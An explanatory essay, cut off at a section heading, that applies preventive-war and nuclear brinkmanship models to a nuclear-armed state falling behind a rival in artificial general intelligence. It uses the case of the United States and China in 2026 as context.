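# Would a nuclear-armed state falling behind an AGI leader accept decline or risk nuclear war?

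## The question, the choices and the lack of direct evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Many of the people building it expect that the first country to have it will pull ahead of the others in wealth and military power. But a country with nuclear weapons can fall far behind in everything else and still be able to destroy its rival's cities.

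Nobody knows how such a country would behave as it fell behind. It might accept decline, resist by means short of war, or deliberately risk nuclear war to stop its decline. Much depends on its existential threshold, the point at which its leaders stop weighing each loss separately and judge that any further loss would threaten the survival of the state or of their own rule.

### A widening lead

Suppose two nuclear-armed states have economies of equal size, but one is ahead in AGI (the leader) and the other is falling behind (the laggard). If the leader's economy grows by 20% a year and the laggard's by 3%, the leader's economy will be about twice as large after five years and more than four times as large after ten. The 20% is only an illustration, but in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series on the race to AGI, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner finds growth in the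 tens of percent a year plausible once machines can do all labour.

By the second year, the leader's factories are making millions of autonomous drones, and the laggard's air defences run out of missiles in every exercise. By the fourth, the leader's AI systems find holes in the laggard's networks faster than its engineers can close them. Messages that AI has tailored to individual readers shift opinion in neighbouring countries and, to some extent, in the laggard itself. One of the laggard's allies switches sides, and a disputed island changes hands in an afternoon. Throughout, the laggard's missile submarines are at sea, and the leader's government knows that it would lose some of its own cities if it attacked the laggard's capital.

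The leader in this scenario has a sub-nuclear advantage, meaning it is superior in everything except the ability to escape nuclear retaliation. To show how lopsided the fighting could become, Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, could give a similar margin. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison covers only the non-nuclear part of the contest, which the laggard is already losing.

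### Whether the arsenal survives

A state has a secure second strike if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons even after an enemy has struck first. This depends on how many of its warheads would still reach their targets. If an attacker destroyed nine in ten of a rival's 300 warheads and shot down half of the remainder in flight, fifteen would still arrive, and few governments would accept losing fifteen cities to win a war.

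Everything that follows assumes that the laggard keeps this ability and that both sides know it. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to end it. He predicts that better sensors would find even quiet submarines, mouse-sized drones would sabotage launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less sure. They point out that warheads and missiles can run on 1950s technology, that nobody can hack weapons that are not on a network, and that physics limits how far usable sound from a submarine's engine carries through churning water. They concede that the systems that transmit launch orders may be easier to attack. Both views rest on informed conjecture.

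The laggard's doubts would matter even if they were mistaken. A government that expected to lose its deterrent within two years would have a reason to act while the deterrent still worked, and the leader could hardly reassure it, since no inspection can prove that a secret capability does not exist. Goldstein and Salib describe steps such a government might take short of attacking. It could give more people launch authority, so that the force could still launch if the president were killed. It could build a "dead hand", a system that launches automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the launch. It could also threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own soil and wreck the global climate. Each of these measures raises the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch. A laggard that doubts its arsenal therefore faces a different decision from one that trusts it, so evidence about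 confident states is a poor guide to how a doubtful one would act.

### What a surviving arsenal protects

Goldstein and Salib argue that a secure second strike would protect the homeland of a state that lost the AGI race, but not its influence abroad. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, they observe, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. By the same reasoning, a United States that had lost the AGI race could still deter an invasion of its own territory but probably could not deter Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. They think it would also lose proxy wars, in which the great powers fight through smaller states.

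The leader might therefore feel free to press its advantage in smaller contests. Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, described this effect in the 1960s, and scholars call it the stability–instability paradox. The more certain both sides are that neither can win an all-out nuclear war, the less they fear that a small fight will grow into one, and the safer it seems to start a small fight. Either state could reason this way. The leader could seize the island, or the laggard could cut the leader's undersea cables, trusting the other not to escalate to all-out nuclear war.

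Scholars disagree about how far that trust is justified. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*, distinguishes two readings of the paradox. In the usual reading, the nuclear stalemate limits escalation, so states can fight limited wars at negligible risk of a nuclear one. In the reading Johnson favours, small conflicts can get out of hand, and states sometimes start them to use that shared danger to extract concessions. Johnson supports this reading with two fictional scenarios of a Taiwan crisis, which show how escalation might happen but not how often it would.

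Snyder listed events that could suddenly make it seem dangerous not to strike first, including a limited conventional war that a state is at risk of losing. In the scenario above, the laggard would be losing nearly every such war it fought. The ceiling, if there is one, may therefore be weakest for the laggard, which needs it most.

### Accept, resist or gamble

Accepting decline would mean giving way in disputes, shrinking foreign commitments to what the state can still defend, and perhaps buying AGI services from the leader on the leader's terms. Nobody would die, and if Goldstein and Salib are right, the state would keep its territory. But any bargain would depend on the leader's future goodwill, because the leader cannot bind itself not to exploit the greater power it will have later. Theorists call this a commitment problem.

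A laggard that resists by limited means can try to catch up. Aschenbrenner describes how China could do this by building more data centres and power plants than the United States and stealing its algorithms. He notes that China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and that its factories could already make chips with the same generation of manufacturing process as Nvidia's A100, an important AI processor. Espionage might save the laggard most of the work, because it could run the leader's own AGI if it stole the finished model's weights (the numbers that training produces). The laggard can also covertly sabotage data centres, build more warheads and submarines, or join with other states that fear the leader.

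A larger arsenal makes retaliation more certain but does nothing for the economy. Sabotage delays the leader, which helps only a state that can use the time to catch up. Sabotage also has no clear upper limit. Malicious code in a cooling system is a limited means and a missile strike on the same building is an act of war, but many possible operations lie between them.

There are two kinds of gamble, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the other. In a preventive attack, a state starts a war now because it fears being weaker later. (In a pre-emptive attack, it believes the enemy is about to strike.) Here the laggard would try to destroy the source of the leader's advantage. If the leader also has a secure second strike, an all-out nuclear attack would be close to suicide. A preventive attack would therefore more likely be a limited one on data centres, chip factories or power stations,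 and the laggard would be betting that the leader would not respond with nuclear weapons.

Brinkmanship puts pressure on the leader's government without destroying its data centres. The laggard deliberately raises the shared risk of nuclear war, by putting forces on alert, blockading a port or firing a warning shot, until the leader backs down. Robert Powell, a political scientist whom Johnson quotes, describes brinkmanship as taking steps that "raise the risk that events will go out of control". The laggard need not want a war, but it must be willing to run more risk than the leader. A state's critical risk is the highest chance of nuclear war it would run rather than concede.

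The two gambles can also fail in different ways. A preventive attack can fail because the leader retaliates or rebuilds in eighteen months. Brinkmanship can fail because the leader calls the laggard's bluff, or because the crisis gets out of control before either government backs down. Even if brinkmanship succeeds, the laggard gains only a promise, such as to halt an AGI project, which it must rely on while the balance of power keeps shifting against it.

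### The gap between the United States and China in late 2026

Most writers have the United States and China in mind as the rivals, and the United States is ahead. The research group Epoch AI compiles a capabilities index from many benchmark tests, and every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American. In Epoch's data, which run to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to fourteen months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind.

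The most recent estimate is smaller, at 93 days. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long before 3 December 2026 a publicly available closed model had first reached the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The lag was 64 days when the weights came out a month earlier, and it grows by a day each day until the next release, so any single figure depends on when it is measured. Raschka compares open models with closed ones rather than China with the United States, and leaves out models that companies keep private. Any American lead in unreleased models would add to this gap.

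Hacking is one part of the advantage that the laggard would face. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best open models, both Chinese, trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch) found a similar lag for a newer Chinese model. A few months can still mean a large difference in ability. When the British and American institutes tested an earlier Kimi model, K3, it got on average to step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models got to step 28.5 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 never achieved full control of the target software in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the American models did so in about 20.

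There are reasons to expect the gap to grow, mostly to do with computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. They think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030 because export controls block its best ways to grow. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

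Chinese companies have made up for some of this by using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting chips abroad and training their own models on the outputs of American ones. In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) writes that Washington and the American laboratories moved in November 2026 to shut off all three at once. He now puts the American lead at nine months, up from three to six months.

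The steadily widening lead is a hypothesis. For three years the gap has grown and shrunk within a range of months, and the gap in hacking narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. The United States also has not turned its better models into the runaway economy and drone fleets described above.

If AI progress doubles in speed, the same seven-month lag becomes twice as large a gap in capability. Aschenbrenner argues that if AI begins to improve itself quickly, a lead of only months could be decisive. Whether that happens will matter more to the trailing state than exactly how many months behind it is today.

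### Why the evidence is indirect

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and no two nuclear powers have fought each other with AI-enabled forces. Johnson cites both facts to explain why research on escalation is thin, and adds that case studies rely heavily on the rivalries between India and Pakistan and between the United States and the Soviet Union. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weaker evidence of low risk than it looks. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year since then, the world would still have had about a 44% chance of reaching 2026 without one. No nuclear-armed state has ever lost ground to a rival in its economy, conventional forces, cyber operations and influence all at once, as quickly as AGI might make possible.

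The remaining evidence concerns cases that resemble this one in some respects. Formal models can show when a declining state would prefer war now to weakness later, or how much nuclear risk it would accept, but they cannot show what values real leaders place on war or weakness. Japan chose to attack a far stronger United States in 1941, before nuclear weapons existed. The Soviet Union and other nuclear-armed states have fallen behind their rivals, though more slowly than a laggard might in an AGI race. Statistical studies cover many more cases of decline, but only a few involve nuclear weapons on both sides.

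Experiments and war games can put people in something close to the laggard's position, but their choices put no lives at risk. Governments publish statements of what would lead them to use nuclear weapons, but they have good reasons to keep those statements vague or to exaggerate. Only a small group of analysts has written directly about what a laggard would do in a race to AGI, and they have had to rely on the same indirect evidence as everyone else.

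## Models of why declining states go to war

Political scientists agree that large shifts of power are dangerous, but they disagree about whether the rising or the declining state starts the war. A state losing an AGI race fits neither view well, because it already ranks second and is falling further behind.

### Rising challengers and declining powers

A. F. K. Organski and Robert Gilpin argued that the danger of war is greatest when a challenger nears parity with the leading state, a shift Organski called a power transition. While one state is far stronger than the rest, it has the interest and the strength to keep order. Once a challenger has grown nearly as strong, it wants the status and rewards that the existing order denies it, and it now has a fair chance of taking them by force.

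Dale Copeland, who defends the opposite view in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), argues that a rising state has reason to delay an attack, because by waiting it could win more easily and with fewer losses. He also uses Organski's own figures against him. Organski and Jacek Kugler concluded that Germany had clearly passed Britain by 1913, so the two countries were no longer at parity when war came. In Copeland's account, German leaders started both world wars only after they saw that Germany was about to decline.

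Preventive-war theory explains why declining states go to war. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) object that weak and rising states have gone to war too, citing Germany and Japan in the Second World War. Yet a preventive-war account classes Germany as a declining state. The label depends on which rival and which measure of power a scholar picks, which is a reason for caution about any tally of wars that declining states have started.

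Power-transition theory gives little guidance on how a state falling behind an AGI leader would behave. Organski and Gilpin were thinking of a second-ranked state on its way up, not one that had expected to catch up and now sees the gap widening. If danger does peak at parity in this case too, the riskiest years would be the early ones, while the two states were still close, and the risk would fade as the leader pulled away.

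In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), Jack Levy argues that any state declining relative to a particular adversary can have a motive for preventive war, even if its own strength is growing. He expects the motive to be stronger the faster the state expects to decline, the further behind it expects to end up, the more likely it thinks a later war is, and the better its chance of winning now with acceptable losses.

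A state falling behind in an AGI race would expect to decline fast and far. But its chance of winning a war with acceptable losses would be poor from the start, and Levy thinks such poor odds are why weaker states rarely start preventive wars. He mentions Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor as a possible exception.

Copeland's model comes closest to describing a state falling behind an AGI leader. He expects the strongest military power to start a major war when it sees itself declining, and he thinks the danger grows when its leaders believe the decline is deep and inevitable. If there are several great powers, the declining state must be well ahead of each of the others to attack, since it may have to fight a coalition. If there are only two, it can attack when the two are equal, and sometimes when it is the weaker one.

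The United States and China are closer to a two-power world than Europe was in 1914. But in Copeland's older two-power examples (Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs), the two sides were about equal when war came. A state that had been losing ground to an AGI leader for ten years would be far from equal to its rival. The states in those examples also had no nuclear weapons.

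### A deal that nobody can enforce

It is not obvious why a declining state would fight at all, since war is destructive and there should be some peaceful division that both sides prefer. Suppose two states each have an even chance of winning everything in dispute, and war would destroy a fifth of it. Each can expect 40% of the original value from fighting, so both would do better with any division that gives each of them more than that.

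Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, attributes the failure to reach such a deal to the commitment problem. The rising state would willingly promise to keep sharing generously once it is stronger, because that would avoid a war now. But both governments can foresee that it will then demand more. This problem can arise even if neither government is greedy or mistaken about the other.

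So a declining state may go to war even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. In Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept". His example is the Gulf War. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but an Iraq that controlled the Gulf's oil could have dictated terms to countries that depended on it. A laggard with nuclear submarines at sea is similarly unlikely to be invaded, but has good reason to fear twenty years of one-sided bargains.

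Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism lies behind several kinds of war that theorists had treated separately. A state that is weak now but will soon be strong must offer its rival enough to prevent war. It can offer what it is able to hand over today, plus whatever it will still be willing to share once it is stronger. If power shifts far enough and fast enough, the rival will prefer war to even the best credible offer.

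### When fighting now looks better

Powell's condition sets the total value of everything in dispute, counted over all time, at 1. The laggard puts weight δ on the future and 1 − δ on the present. If it fights now, it expects a share p of everything and loses c by fighting, so war is worth p − c.

Now suppose it does not fight and the leader concedes everything today. That is worth 1 − δ, since today is only part of the total. Afterwards the leader is stronger, and the laggard can count on a smaller share, f, which is worth δf. The laggard therefore prefers to fight now if

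p − c > (1 − δ) + δf

Suppose p = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and war costs 0.2. These numbers, like all the others below, are only illustrative. Fighting now is then worth 0.3 to the laggard. A total concession by the leader today is worth 0.1, so the laggard fights if it expects f to be less than about 0.22.

The size of f depends on how hard the leader bargains. In Fearon's version, the leader makes every demand and presses until the laggard is only just willing to accept peace. The laggard then ends up with f = p′ − c, where p′ is the share it could expect from a later war. War follows once p′ drops below about 0.42, which is not a large fall from 0.50.

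The laggard has much less reason to fight if the leader will be generous later. The leader can credibly promise the laggard, at most, everything beyond what the leader could win by fighting, which equals p′ plus the leader's cost of war. If that cost is also 0.2, p′ has to fall to about 0.02 before the laggard prefers to fight. How much the laggard fears decline therefore depends heavily on who will hold the bargaining power afterwards, and an AGI leader would probably hold most of it.

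The speed of the shift also matters, because it determines how much concessions made before the leader pulls ahead are worth. Suppose the laggard discounts the future by 5% a year. If the leader needs ten years to pull ahead, those years carry about 40% of the total weight. Full concessions during that time would be worth 0.4, more than the 0.3 from war, so the laggard would keep the peace even if it expected nothing afterwards. If the leader needs only one year, full concessions would be worth 0.05, and the laggard would go to war if p′ were below about 0.46.

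Krainin (2015) shows, however, that slow shifts in power can also cause preventive war if they persist, and that the war may come only after a delay. The laggard considers all the losses it expects, and many small ones can add up to a loss worth fighting over. A few years of peace after the leader pulls ahead would therefore not prove that the laggard had accepted its decline.

### What a nuclear arsenal changes

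In the examples so far, war destroys a modest part of what the two sides are fighting over. A state could lose far more in a nuclear war than in the dispute itself. Suppose the laggard would lose three times the value of everything at stake, so that c = 3. War now is worth −2.5, while peace is worth 0.1 even if the laggard is left with nothing from tomorrow on, so the laggard is better off with peace. With these values of p and δ, the same is true whenever c is above 0.4.

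The calculation changes only if peace can be worse than nothing. Foreign occupation, the execution of the country's leaders or the end of the nation might count as worse. If f = −L represents such a peace, the laggard prefers nuclear war now only if L is greater than about 2.9. Peace would have to be nearly as bad as nuclear war itself, so on this reasoning only an extreme decline would reach the existential threshold. Losing an island, an ally or half the country's export markets would fall far short of it.

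The laggard's arsenal gives it a further reason to hold back. If the arsenal will survive, the laggard could fight a nuclear war next year on the same terms as today. The leader could then never push it below −2.5, because at that point it would rather fight. War today would be better for the laggard only if peace were worse than −2.9, so it does better to wait. Whatever the numbers, waiting is better as long as the terms of a later war are no worse, because the laggard enjoys what it has today and can still fight tomorrow.

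Fearon notes that if the declining state could commit itself to fight later rather than accept new demands, its bargaining power would not fall and it would have no need to fight now. A surviving nuclear arsenal gives a state that has fallen behind in AGI the means to fight later, but not necessarily the will, so a government that expected its successors to give in could not fully rely on that option.

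A lagging state has a stronger motive to act early if its nuclear arsenal is eroding, because once it can no longer retaliate, nothing limits how bad the peace could become. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on the blog Strange Cities, makes this argument about a state that has fallen far behind and expects its rival to become able to prevent retaliation. Such a state might see no better option than starting a war before that happens. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, published on LessWrong, also uses Fearon's model and finds a significant risk of war before one state reaches superintelligence.

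The conclusions of the two essays come from a model and depend on its assumptions. They are most relevant if, as Aschenbrenner expects, superintelligence defeats nuclear deterrence, and much less relevant if Goldstein and Salib are right that arsenals will mostly survive.

A laggard could also spend more on keeping its arsenal safe, but Powell describes how the cost of arming can itself lead to war. A state that must arm forever to preserve peace may prefer to fight if arming would cost more than removing the threat. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into dictatorship, and that the United States might have to consider starting the war at the best moment.

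Eisenhower wrote before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Against a rival that can retaliate in full, war would be worse than almost any military budget. The cost of arming would more likely tempt a laggard with a shrinking share of the world's wealth to use cheap and dangerous substitutes, such as the automatic launch systems that Goldstein and Salib describe.

None of this rules out a limited preventive attack, such as a strike on data centres. Suppose the laggard would certainly lose 0.1 from such a strike, and would lose 3 if it led to nuclear war. If the laggard expects to be left with nothing after today, it strikes as long as it puts the chance of nuclear war below 10%. This result assumes that p is 0.5 and that the strike settles the contest for good. Fearon and Powell both assume that war does so, but the assumption poorly fits an attack on buildings that the leader could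 replace. If the strike secures only a share of 0.2, the laggard gains nothing from it even with no risk of nuclear war.

The laggard might also lose ground through a series of small concessions, each of which weakens its position in the next dispute. Fearon later modelled this, as Powell describes it, with two states contesting territory that is itself a source of power. The rising state asks for a little more each time, but little enough that the other prefers to concede, and the two never fight. War occurs only when a single concession would abruptly shift the balance of power, as giving up a mountain pass might.

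The size of the jump needed to cause war again depends on who has the bargaining power. Powell shows that if the rising side has it and both sides are patient, a jump of any size can be enough. If the declining side has it and war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the odds must shift by at least 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, no possible jump is large enough.

In Fearon's model, a state falling behind could lose islands and allies for years without ever reaching a point at which it would fight. A single step that changed what it could do in a war, such as a breakthrough in tracking submarines, might make it fight. Levy gives a non-nuclear example in a later article on preventive war. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 partly because the Trans-Siberian Railway, once complete, would let Russia send far more force to East Asia.

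### Accepting a higher risk of war

If nuclear war is almost never worthwhile, a declining state with a working arsenal should almost never choose it. Levy cites the political scientist Richard Betts, who estimated that the likelihood of preventive war was close to zero through most of the nuclear age up to the mid-1980s. Betts considered pre-emption considerably more likely.

Copeland argues that leaders usually choose among policies that each carry some chance of a war nobody wanted, rather than directly between war and peace. A conciliatory policy carries little risk of war but may let the decline continue. A hard line, such as starting a crisis to force concessions, may slow the decline but raises the chance that the two sides spiral into war. The deeper and more certain the decline looks, the more of that risk a leader will accept. Copeland argues that in each of the main crises of the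 early Cold War, including the Cuban missile crisis, the state that foresaw its own decline began the dangerous period.

Fearon reads July 1914 in much the same way, though nobody then had nuclear weapons. German leaders feared Russia's growing power, which made them willing to run a serious risk of a general war. But at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would give way. Fearon doubts that the preventive motive caused the war by itself, and thinks that in this and other cases it mainly made a government more willing to take risks.

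The problem with Copeland's version is that it is hard to prove wrong. Nearly every government fears some kind of decline, and he counts economic power and long-term potential as well as military strength, so a historian who looks for the fear after a crisis will usually find it. The theory needs a way to tell beforehand which fears will lead to risky behaviour.

Fear of stumbling into war can also hold governments back. Under the theory of the nuclear revolution, two states that can destroy each other have less reason to compete and are less likely to fight. *Just Like Yesterday?* (Avey 2023) reviews four books by scholars who reject the theory and expect nuclear-armed states to keep competing intensely. It finds that the books still support one of the theory's main claims, that fear of inadvertent escalation restrains states that are vulnerable to each other. A state falling behind in AGI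 would fear both escalation and decline, and the models cannot show which fear is stronger.

A declining state can also fight a preventive war without attacking the leader. In *Putin's Preventive War* (2025), the political scientist Barry Posen uses preventive-war theory to explain Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. He considers this strategic motive alongside the better-known explanation that Putin acted from nationalist or imperialist ideology. If Posen is right, a state with a large nuclear arsenal started a preventive war against a country without nuclear weapons. An AGI laggard might likewise attack a non-nuclear country whose factories supply the leader, and rely on its own nuclear arsenal to deter the leader from intervening.

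### Divided governments, uncertain shifts and catching up

In these models each state is a single decision-maker. Powell instead splits a state into two factions, one of which is in power. That faction may prefer a war that is bad for the country if winning would help it keep office. Suppose it has a 30% chance of staying in power if it accepts a settlement and a 90% chance if it fights and wins. Suppose also that whoever governs takes 90% of the state's resources, that the state has an even chance of winning, and that war destroys a fifth of what is at stake. A united state would accept any settlement that gave it more than 40% of what is at stake. The faction in power would hold out for about 96%, far more than the other side would concede.

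A regime may face an existential threat long before its country does, if its leaders expect to lose power by accepting decline. Generals can also push for war. Levy notes that Bismarck several times blocked the German army's demands for preventive war, and that the military gradually gained the upper hand after he left office in 1890. Nuclear weapons weaken these motives, because a war that destroys the state would leave both leaders and generals with nothing. But the motive remains for a ruler who expects to be overthrown and killed with or without a war, and so has little to lose.

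The models also assume that both sides can see how power will shift, but in an AGI race they probably could not. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a rival might doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. Each doubt raises the f the rival expects and so weakens its motive for war. Patell and Guest think these doubts also make it easier for the leader to offer enough reassurance.

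Doubt can also make a laggard more willing to attack. Suppose it expects a tolerable peace worth 0.3 but sees a small chance that the leader will disarm it and leave it at −3. If it thinks it could attack preventively with total losses of only 0.2, a chance of about 2.5% is enough to make attacking look better than waiting. A laggard whose only option for attack was all-out nuclear war would still wait. Secrecy about AI progress therefore matters most if the laggard believes it can strike effectively with small losses.

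The models' least realistic assumption is that a declining state can only go to war or accept its decline. Levy lists two other responses, finding allies and rebuilding the economy. He suspects that great powers hesitate to trust their long-term security to allies, and he thinks rebuilding is the better choice when the military threat is not immediate. He adds that the less time a state has to correct its decline, the stronger its incentive for military action.

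A laggard's chance of catching up can determine whether it should fight. Suppose the laggard that would lose 0.2 by fighting expects its share from a later war to fall from 0.5 to 0.3. By the formula, it should fight now. But if it thinks it has a better than 60% chance of getting back to 0.5 soon afterwards, it should wait. Patell and Guest point out that a rival might expect an American advantage to be temporary.

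The leader has some control over how hopeless the future looks to the laggard. Copeland's later work, as the magazine Responsible Statecraft describes it, centres on expectations about trade. States that fear losing access to crucial markets turn to hard-line policies that often lead to war, and he finds that economic interdependence played a moderate to strong part in thirty of forty case periods. Cutting a laggard off from AI chips and foreign computing power slows it down, but it also gives the laggard's government reason to think it cannot catch up peacefully, which lowers f in the formula.

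## Models of nuclear brinkmanship

A government that would never deliberately start a nuclear war may still try to frighten its rival with the possibility of one. If a state is losing every other contest, this may be the only pressure it has left. Theorists have studied this tactic, called brinkmanship, since the 1960s, and their models are mostly about how much danger each side will accept before it gives way.

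### Threats that leave something to chance

Once two states each have a secure second strike, neither can credibly threaten to start an all-out nuclear war, because doing so would lead to its own destruction. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, describes the economist Thomas Schelling's solution to this problem. A state can credibly start or prolong a crisis that might turn into a nuclear war, even if it would never choose one. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. He imagined two people in a boat, one of whom wants the other to row. The other won't believe a threat to tip the boat over and drown them both, but may well row if the first starts rocking the boat, because it could capsize by accident.

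Brinkmanship works only if the danger of nuclear war is real. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) lists several ways a conventional war could turn nuclear without either government wanting it. Officers might mistake a false alarm for an attack, which is more likely in wartime. Troops might hit something vital because of a faulty GPS unit or a misread map. One side might bomb a communications network and accidentally cut the other's links to its nuclear forces.

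Even cautious leaders can engage in brinkmanship. At each stage of a crisis, a government can quit or hold on a little longer at a little more risk, and Powell expects it to dislike both options. He cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's study of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, which is consistent with this. Senior American officials believed that nuclear war could come without either side deciding to start one, and they accepted some of that risk and used it to influence what the Soviet Union did.

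Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) analyze the same crisis numerically, and their results suggest that it came very close to the brink of nuclear war. They also explain why a threat should be no larger than it needs to be. A threat that works does no harm, but a threat can fail, or the threatened event can happen by accident, and then both sides suffer.

### How much risk a loss justifies

Suppose a government can either concede or stand firm, and standing firm brings a chance r of nuclear war. Let W be the value to it of standing firm and prevailing, C the value of conceding and N the value of nuclear war. Standing firm is then worth (1 − r)W + rN on average, and the government should do it as long as that is more than C. The highest risk it should accept, its critical risk, is therefore

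r* = (W − C)/(W − N)

Powell uses the same quantity and calls it a state's resolve. It rises if winning becomes more valuable or conceding becomes worse, and falls if nuclear war becomes worse.

In the table, W is 1 and N is −20, so the state's loss from nuclear war would be twenty times the value of everything in dispute.

| What the state loses by conceding | C | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| A twentieth of what is at stake | 0.95 | 0.24% |
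| A quarter | 0.75 | 1.2% |
| Half | 0.5 | 2.4% |
| Everything | 0 | 4.8% |
| Everything, plus further harm half as bad as nuclear war | −10 | 52% |

The numbers are only illustrative, but whenever nuclear war is far worse than losing the dispute, even a total loss justifies a risk of only a few per cent. In this framework, a state reaches the existential threshold when conceding would bring something much worse, such as foreign occupation. The critical risk then becomes large, and it approaches 100% as C approaches N.

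The formula assumes that the government can estimate r, which is doubtful. In a real crisis nobody would know whether the chance of nuclear war was 0.2% or 5%, and for most of the losses in the table, standing firm would be worth the risk at 0.2% but not at 5%.

### Why small losses may go uncontested

The leader can exploit low critical risks by taking a little at a time. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the method's name to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader, who claimed to have made his rivals cut off one piece of their own party after another. Schelling described the Cold War version, in which an intruder begins "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and then continues gradually.

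Suppose that any confrontation serious enough to stop the leader carries at least a 1% chance of nuclear war. With the values above, the laggard should resist only if it would otherwise lose more than about a fifth of everything at stake. It would accept a risk of up to 4.8% to avoid losing everything at once, but if the leader takes a twentieth of the stakes at a time, the laggard never resists and loses everything after twenty steps.

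The laggard also does not become much readier to fight as its losses mount. When only the last twentieth remains, the critical risk for keeping it is 0.25%, hardly more than for the first twentieth. A government that judged equally valuable losses one at a time would never reach an existential threshold. It would reach one only if the later losses were different in kind (a province instead of an island, or control of its own police), or if it began to see the losses as a series.

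The calculation changes if the laggard sees the islands as a series and believes that giving up the first will eventually lose it everything. Standing firm would save the first island and might also persuade the leader to stop. The laggard should accept a risk of up to 2.6% over that island if it puts the chance of persuading the leader at one half, and up to 0.7% if it puts the chance at one in ten. If any confrontation carries a minimum risk of 1%, the laggard should resist when it sees at least a 16% chance that resistance will end the series.

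In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling explains why a government might see its losses this way. If the United States let the Soviet Union have California, he argues, it could not then convince the Soviets that Oregon or Florida was off limits. If they went on to Texas and the Americans attacked in full force, he writes, "They could sue for breach of promise," because by giving up California the United States would have told them that they could have Texas too.

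This reasoning is useful to a state that wants to stop its rival from making small gains, but it can make a dispute over a minor island as dangerous as one over a capital. Schelling also notes that a state cannot decide by itself which places have the status of California, since that depends partly on what its rival believes. He thought Western governments had strengthened Soviet deterrence by talking about China as if it were part of the Soviet homeland. An AGI leader that described every small gain as a step towards its rival's collapse would make a similar mistake. The laggard may also try to give distant places this status by declaring red lines.

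If the laggard starts to think in terms of a series only after it has lost half of what was at stake, it should accept at most a 2.4% risk of nuclear war to save the other half. On these numbers, it has more reason to gamble early than after losing half. Its willingness to take risks rises sharply again only if further losses would threaten the state or regime.

### A crisis as an auction

The critical risk is the upper limit on the risk a state will run, and states in a crisis would usually stop well below it. Powell shows why by treating a crisis as an auction in which the bids are levels of risk. The longer the crisis lasts, the higher the chance that it has got out of control, and each state decides how long to hold on. If the leader will accept a 2% risk and the laggard 3%, both run a 2% risk, at which point the leader quits and, if disaster has not already struck, the laggard prevails.

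If everyone knows which state will hold out longer, the less resolute state has no reason to start a crisis, because it would risk nuclear war and still lose. Powell concludes that brinkmanship crises occur only when it is unclear which side is more resolute, so that each can hope the other will give way.

In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less. A state whose own resolve is 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%. Running a higher risk would make it somewhat more likely to prevail, but it would face more danger for as long as the other side held on. Powell also traces how the danger changes as one state comes to look tougher. The danger is low while that state seems weak, rises as it becomes unclear which side is more resolute, and falls again once that state seems clearly more resolute.

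In Powell's 1987 model of brinkmanship, the less resolute state sometimes prevails, and some states are more likely to escalate against a more resolute opponent. These results arise because each government is uncertain about the other and acts on what it believes.

The same uncertainty could build up during a long decline. Each time the laggard gives up something small, the leader has more reason to expect it to give up the next thing. But the laggard may be getting close to a loss that it would run a large risk to avoid. The leader would then press hard just when past concessions were least useful for predicting the laggard's response, and the laggard would have trouble convincing the leader that it would not back down again.

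### What a sub-nuclear advantage changes

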